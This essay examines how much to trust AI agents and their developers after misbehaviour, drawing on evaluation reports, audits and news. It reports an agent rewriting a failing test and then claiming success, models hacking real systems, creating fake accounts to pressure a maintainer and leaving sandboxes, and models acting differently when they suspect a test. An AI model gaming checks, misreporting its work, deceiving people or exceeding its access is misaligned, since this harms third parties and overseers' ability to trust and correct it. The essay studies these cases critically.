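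The comparison with people has limits. A tendency to produce good software isn't goodwill in Baier's sense, and if Ryan is right that the agent isn't responsible, a bad disposition alone doesn't make resentment fitting. The part of the one-way claim that mainly carries over is the one about good reasons, that evidence of a bad aim in one matter is a reason for doubt in other matters.

When an AI agent misbehaves on one task, how much of its other work to doubt depends on how general the disposition behind the misbehaviour is. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes "pervasive" from "context-dependent" misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means, roughly, a tendency to act in ways the developers didn't intend. If a hotel's agent always puts appearing finished ahead of everything else, the owner should doubt all its work. If it does so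 only when a test is nearly impossible to pass honestly, she should doubt its work on hard faults. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe pervasive misalignment. It is less confident about the context-dependent kind, and lists among the report's limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

### Errors and deception

Language models get facts wrong. If the agent tells the owner that a piece of software came out in 2023 when it came out in 2024, the mistake tells her about its competence, and she should look up dates herself. The report that every test passed is different, because the agent had just rewritten the test. It had the correct information, and the false impression helped it get the result it was pursuing. Those are reasonable grounds for calling the report deceptive, whether or not the agent has feelings about it.

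Some incidents from 2026 fall between these two cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test, leaving it connected to the real internet. The models' task was to break into simulated systems, so they did real damage to people's security partly because people had misinformed them. This is fairly close to an honest mistake, though a more careful agent might have stopped to ask whether the systems were real.

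A later incident is harder to excuse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a similar test with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer wasn't part of the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

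Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence that any of them caused real-world harm, and accepted that its test design had partly enabled them. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 might be excused if it believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. Bluffing in poker isn't lying, and deceiving a simulated person in a hacking exercise may not be either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by building simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations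 where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The model's conclusion that nobody is real looks more like motivated reasoning than ignorance, much as a mechanic might see more worn brake pads when business is slow. The conclusion removes an obstacle to finishing the task, so a model disposed to finish the task may reach it too easily. The model's answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the same information was guiding it during the attack. But if it could have got the right answer by asking itself the question, its failure to ask does little to excuse it.

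Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because an excuse that a model can produce for almost any target offers little reassurance.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can test directly whether an AI model that misbehaves in one area also misbehaves in others. They train a model to misbehave in one narrow way, then observe how it behaves elsewhere.

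*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known experiment of this kind, by Betley and colleagues. They took several trained models and fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on a smaller set of examples, in which an assistant answered with code that contained security vulnerabilities. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general prompts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

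The misconduct didn't spread in models that the researchers trained on secure code, or in models that they trained on insecure code framed as educational. A teacher who asks for an example of a vulnerability to show a class gets what she needs, but someone who wants a working program doesn't if it contains a hidden vulnerability. So insecure code alone doesn't seem to have been enough to make the misconduct spread, and the purpose of the code seems to have mattered.

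This resembles the distinction between a breach and an honest failure, except that here the misconduct itself spread, not just someone's doubt about it. It gives some support to the premise that bad aims in one matter are evidence of bad aims in another, at least for models like these.

The result has more than one possible explanation. The fine-tuning may have given the models a general disposition to behave badly, of which insecure code was one example. Or it may have weakened the earlier training that had kept them well behaved, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, "How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs", suggests. If the first explanation is right, the hotel owner has reason to worry about sabotage. If the second is right, she should worry more about what the agent would do when a request or a difficult task tempts it to misbehave.

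She also can't apply the experiment directly to her own case. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained the bad behaviour into their models, while she has only observed it in her agent. The cases are similar if her agent rewrites tests because its training rewarded passing them by any means, but not if it misread an instruction to "update the tests". The size of the effect also varied between models, and a model can show the effect on general prompts without most of its answers turning bad. The experiment makes broad misconduct a serious possibility to check for, but it isn't nearly enough reason to assume it.

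### Why good behaviour in tests is ambiguous

A developer can retrain a model that has misbehaved, but then has to find out whether the training changed the model's disposition or only its behaviour in tests.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model.

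This looks like a large improvement on Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. "Suspicion" here refers only to what appears in the model's reasoning or internal activity.

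A model can suspect that it is being tested and then ignore the suspicion, so a more useful figure would show how often suspicion affects what the model does. Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems connected to a concrete choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

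Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox in 39 scenarios out of 100 and Mythos 5.2 in about three. Suspicion could explain the whole improvement if Mythos 5.2 had the same disposition as Mythos 5 but held back whenever it suspected a test. It would then have had to suspect a test in about 36 of those 39 scenarios, or 92% of them. That looks possible given the 96% figure and unlikely given the 43% figure, but neither comes from the sandbox test, so they don't show whether suspicion explains the whole improvement.

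Opus 5.5 is a better guide to the cause of the improvement. It went outside the sandbox about as rarely as Mythos 5.2, but awareness of a test seems to have affected its choices less often. If suspicion of a test were the main reason for the good behaviour, we would expect Opus 5.5 to behave worse. So better training probably explains a good part of the improvement, though a comparison of two models from the same company is weak evidence.

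According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), even Anthropic and AISI, who were closest to the tests, disagreed about whether newer models than Mythos 5 had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that an earlier version of Mythos was so capable that it was almost bound to look aligned, since it had every incentive to. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz still tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low.

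Being watched seems to change some models' behaviour. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, mentions that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once told about a monitor. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

However, a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly on the assumption that they were simulated. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing seems to be at stake. So cheema's main complaint is reasonable. Anthropic reports how often its model is aware of being tested, but says little about how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, says "it's also prudent to behave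 as if the consequences may be real".

If a model followed that guidance perfectly, its suspicions wouldn't matter, but it is hard to confirm by testing that a model does so. Ten clean runs by a model that suspects it is being tested are weak evidence of a good disposition, like ten honest repairs by a mechanic who knows about the inspections.

### Which work to doubt

After finding the rewritten test, the hotel owner should first doubt the agent's other reports of success. The agent would report that every test passed whether or not the software worked, much as a dishonest mechanic tells every customer that a part needs replacing. She can usually believe the agent when it reports that it couldn't fix a fault, unless she has evidence that it was avoiding work.

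She should also doubt its scores on tests of ability, since an agent can fake those too. In its research on cheating in evaluations, AISI treats the number of attempts detected as a minimum, because its monitor may have missed some. In one case, somebody had accidentally made a test impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert.

Work that nobody can easily judge deserves the most doubt. AI safety research is a worrying example, because AI companies increasingly use their own models for it. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the concern that a misaligned model could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A subtly bad safety experiment may produce no complaints, whereas hotel guests who have to share a room will eventually complain.

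People who seriously doubt an agent's motives can still rely on some of its work, because they can check the work itself. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check step by step. A reader who thought the models thoroughly dishonest could still accept the proof, after making sure that it proves the right theorem.

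Doubt should also extend to other copies of the agent. A driver cheated by one mechanic has no reason to suspect every other mechanic, but two hotels that use the same model with similar instructions are in effect employing the same worker. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, so evidence of bad dispositions in one is also evidence of them in the other. Later models may differ, though they often share training methods. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The incidents involved cybersecurity tests, but they made the company less certain about its models' alignment in general.

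For the hotel, the right response depends on what the owner discovers.

| Discovery | What to doubt | What she can probably still use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave the wrong release date for some software | Similar facts | Its code, and its reports on its own work |
| It deleted real bookings because she had told it they were test data | Her instructions, and perhaps its caution | Most of its other work |
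| It rewrote a failing test and reported a fix | Its reports of success, especially on hard tasks | Admissions of failure, and code that passes tests it can't change |
| It lied to a guest to get a task done | What it tells anyone, and its unsupervised work in general | Results that someone can check without its help |

Rechecking old jobs may tell her more than setting the agent new tests, because it did those jobs before she had caught it and probably assumed they were ordinary work. Suppose it has done 200 jobs, and she pays a programmer to examine 30 of them at random. If it had cheated on one job in ten, the programmer would have only about a 4% chance of finding nothing wrong. A clean sample would be good evidence that it cheats on fewer than one job in ten, provided the programmer can recognise cheating.

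The programmer shouldn't simply hand the job to another copy of the same agent. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four in which Claude had broken into real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so the company used Claude to review them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known ones is some evidence that the search worked, but it would be more reassuring if another company's model had also done the search.

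## Responding to misbehaviour by AI developers

The hotel owner can pay a programmer to look through her agent's past jobs, but she can't see how its developer trained it or find out about incidents the developer decided not to mention. Most of what she can read about its training and any incidents comes from the company that sells the agent, and that company will sell more agents if she thinks well of it.

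A driver who doubts her mechanic can go to a second garage. It is harder to get a second opinion on an AI developer, because the developer holds most of the evidence and decides who sees it.

### Whether a company has motives

People often say that a company wants or is hiding something, but this may be only a manner of speaking. A company has no feelings, and the executives who make a promise on its behalf may leave before the promise is due.

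Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* argues that we can mostly manage without the idea that groups are trustworthy, and ask only whether they are reliable. She compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. Perhaps nobody personally vouches for the reading, but the people who design and maintain the machine can do so honestly or dishonestly. If a company publishes a misleading report, readers can resent whoever was responsible without knowing their names, just as a householder can resent whoever graffitied her front door.

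In some groups, such as propaganda outfits, doing one's job well means helping to mislead the public. Hawley says that readers can still resent the people who set up such a group or keep it running. She also points out that we can't require other people to be reliable in every way that matters to us, but we can require this of institutions, or at least of public ones. Most AI developers are private companies, but a company that publishes reports on whether its products might cause a catastrophe cannot plausibly claim that its reliability is a private matter.

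Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that Hawley has shifted the burden of proof, but thinks an account of trust based on commitments can meet it. Hawley gives a similar account of trust between individuals. A commitment-based account suits companies rather well, since a company can make and break commitments whether or not it has feelings about them.

For someone deciding what to believe, the dispute may not matter much. A company's incentives, rules and leaders give it dispositions, much as training does for an AI agent. The most useful question about a reassuring report is whether the company would have published it even if the truth had been worse. But a company can change its dispositions faster than most people can, by replacing its chief executive or rewriting its policy, so its good record is weaker evidence after either change.

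### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks from its models, which rated the risk from misalignment as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the part on misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed only the internal version of Anthropic's report, which includes material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims.

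Roughly speaking, a misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is disposed to do something terrible, is able to do it, and gets past the safeguards. Anthropic argued in the report that models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has such a disposition. If it does, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is capable enough, and then a 50% chance that it gets past the safeguards. The risk of catastrophe is

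0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. If the alignment training and the safeguards turned out to be worthless, the first and last numbers would both be 1, and the risk would still be only one in 1,000. But if later models had a 50% chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changed, the risk would be one in 20.

A reader who believes very little of what Anthropic says about alignment can still agree that the risk was low in July 2026, but she can't conclude from this that the risk from a more capable model would also be low.

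Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This second criticism seems more serious, because a rating of "low" is weak evidence if the methods would have produced it even if the risk were higher.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if everything in that version was true.

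Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of how monitoring failed could help a person, or conceivably a model, get around it. But a company that was hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and the public can't tell whether the reason is sincere. The public can still give more weight to the opinion of someone who has seen the examples.

METR's review still depended on Anthropic's honesty, because the reviewers had only Anthropic's own document. An earlier review more clearly distinguishes believing a conclusion from relying on the company's word. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey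 showed little, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields. Similarly, the driver who doesn't believe her mechanic can still accept that her brakes need repair if she hears them grinding.

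### What an outside audit is worth

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to the company similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away, and isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

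The terms of METR's work give some support to this. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it. Working without pay removes one reason to please a company, but an evaluator could still lose the access it depends on.

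When a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows, so praise in them is weaker evidence. Criticism remains credible because publishing it goes against the company's interest, just as the driver can believe her mechanic when he turns down work. An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled would be unlikely to publish "far from adequate".

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but an auditor without authority can still cause a company to find its own mistakes. When Anthropic first searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and having to prepare files for somebody else seems to have been enough to reveal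 the mistake.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse particular requests.

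METR's evaluators explain in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and people who want AI to develop more slowly should probably accept it in some cases, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly how much they are missing.

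A true statement can leave out a lot. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

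A reader might easily have taken the public sentence to mean one and a half, and so worried less, though nobody could call the sentence a lie. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is a reason for an outsider to read the private version, even when the public one contains no errors.

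### The dispute over candour at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The accusation concerned one man's honesty towards those overseeing him, so it is closer to an ordinary breach of trust than anything in METR's reviews.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) recounts that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and that he returned with the support of a reorganised board. The letter shows that the staff wanted him back, but it is weak evidence about his candour, because most of them had presumably never seen what he told the board, and many had money and jobs at stake.

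In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report, of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors, and that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. That last finding doesn't rule out that he was less than candid.

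In 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn video testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its non-profit origins. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati testified Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth when he said this, and she answered "no".

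If Altman had misunderstood the lawyers, his statement was an error, and the remedy was to correct it and send the model for review. If he knew the statement was false, it was a breach of trust, and colleagues would have good reason to stop taking his word on whether a model had been cleared. Murati's testimony supports the second interpretation, but it is her judgement of what Altman was thinking, and she now runs a rival company. Whatever he believed, skipping the review would have broken any commitment OpenAI had made to review every new model.

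A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was candid with his board.

Murati is also an example of relying on someone despite doubts about him. She had concerns about how Altman led the company, yet she worked to bring him back, and in June 2026 she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he hadn't returned. She could think the company needed him and still want to hear from the lawyers herself.

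How far outsiders should extend their doubts about OpenAI's chief executive depends on how the company approves its models. If his word is enough to get a model past the safety board, the doubts extend to every model approved that way. His candour matters much less if the lawyers have to give their approval in writing and the safety board has to see it.

### Matching the response to the failure

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints against Anthropic. One is that the company dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Another is that it wrote to Congress blaming Claude's break-ins on a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back.

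Amodei defends the policy change as necessary for flexibility. A company that openly withdraws a promise hasn't deceived anyone about what it will do next. But people may have supported Anthropic, or taken jobs there, partly because of the promise. Similarly, a mechanic who takes down his "money back if not satisfied" sign before anyone has asked for a refund hasn't cheated his customers, but they would be sensible to trust his next sign less.

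The letter to Congress is harder to classify. Misconfiguration did play a large part in those four incidents, but that explanation also suited Anthropic, and a company can reach a convenient conclusion too quickly without intending to mislead anyone. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the letter better.

The table gives a provisional reading of several cases. Any of them could look different if more evidence came out.

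| Case | How it looks so far | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one | Error | Correction |
| Its first search missed a break-in | Error, perhaps a careless one | Correction, and an outside check of later searches |
| Its public report gave a rosier picture of its monitoring than the private one | Selective disclosure, for unclear reasons | Outside audit of the private version |
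| It dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally | Commitment withdrawn openly | Less reliance on voluntary promises, and a stronger case for binding rules |
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model | A breach if he knew it was false, otherwise an error | Written proof of clearance, and an end to reliance on his word alone if it was a breach |

Amodei replies to Calvin's list mainly with his own list of things Anthropic has done. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and it refuses to sell to companies based in China. It also has strict filters against biological weapons, which he says cost it business. Such choices are some evidence of good aims if they cost the company more than it gains from a better reputation. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several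 of these choices.

Anthropic has also disclosed much that it could have kept quiet. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's own models as practice for obligations that might apply later, and was published with a review by METR. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic admitted that it had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also disclosed an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed, in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the company credit for revealing alarming facts when it didn't have to, as long as it didn't leave out the worst ones.

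If the public punishes every failure that a company admits, the companies that admit least will look safest. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some of them impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Perhaps it was still investigating, or saw no obligation to announce it. But anyone who compared OpenAI with another company during those months by counting known incidents would have counted OpenAI's silence in its favour.

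A legal duty to report serious incidents would remove much of that advantage. It would apply to every developer, so nobody would first have to decide which companies had bad motives. It would need a way to catch companies that failed to report, which outside auditors could also help with. The auditors would be more convincing if companies couldn't veto their reports or end their access.

Ending reliance is mainly an option for customers. The hotel owner can cancel her subscription and buy an agent from another company. The maintainer whose software project Mythos 5 attacked had no subscription to cancel, had never agreed to rely on Anthropic, and could do nothing about how well the company tested its models.
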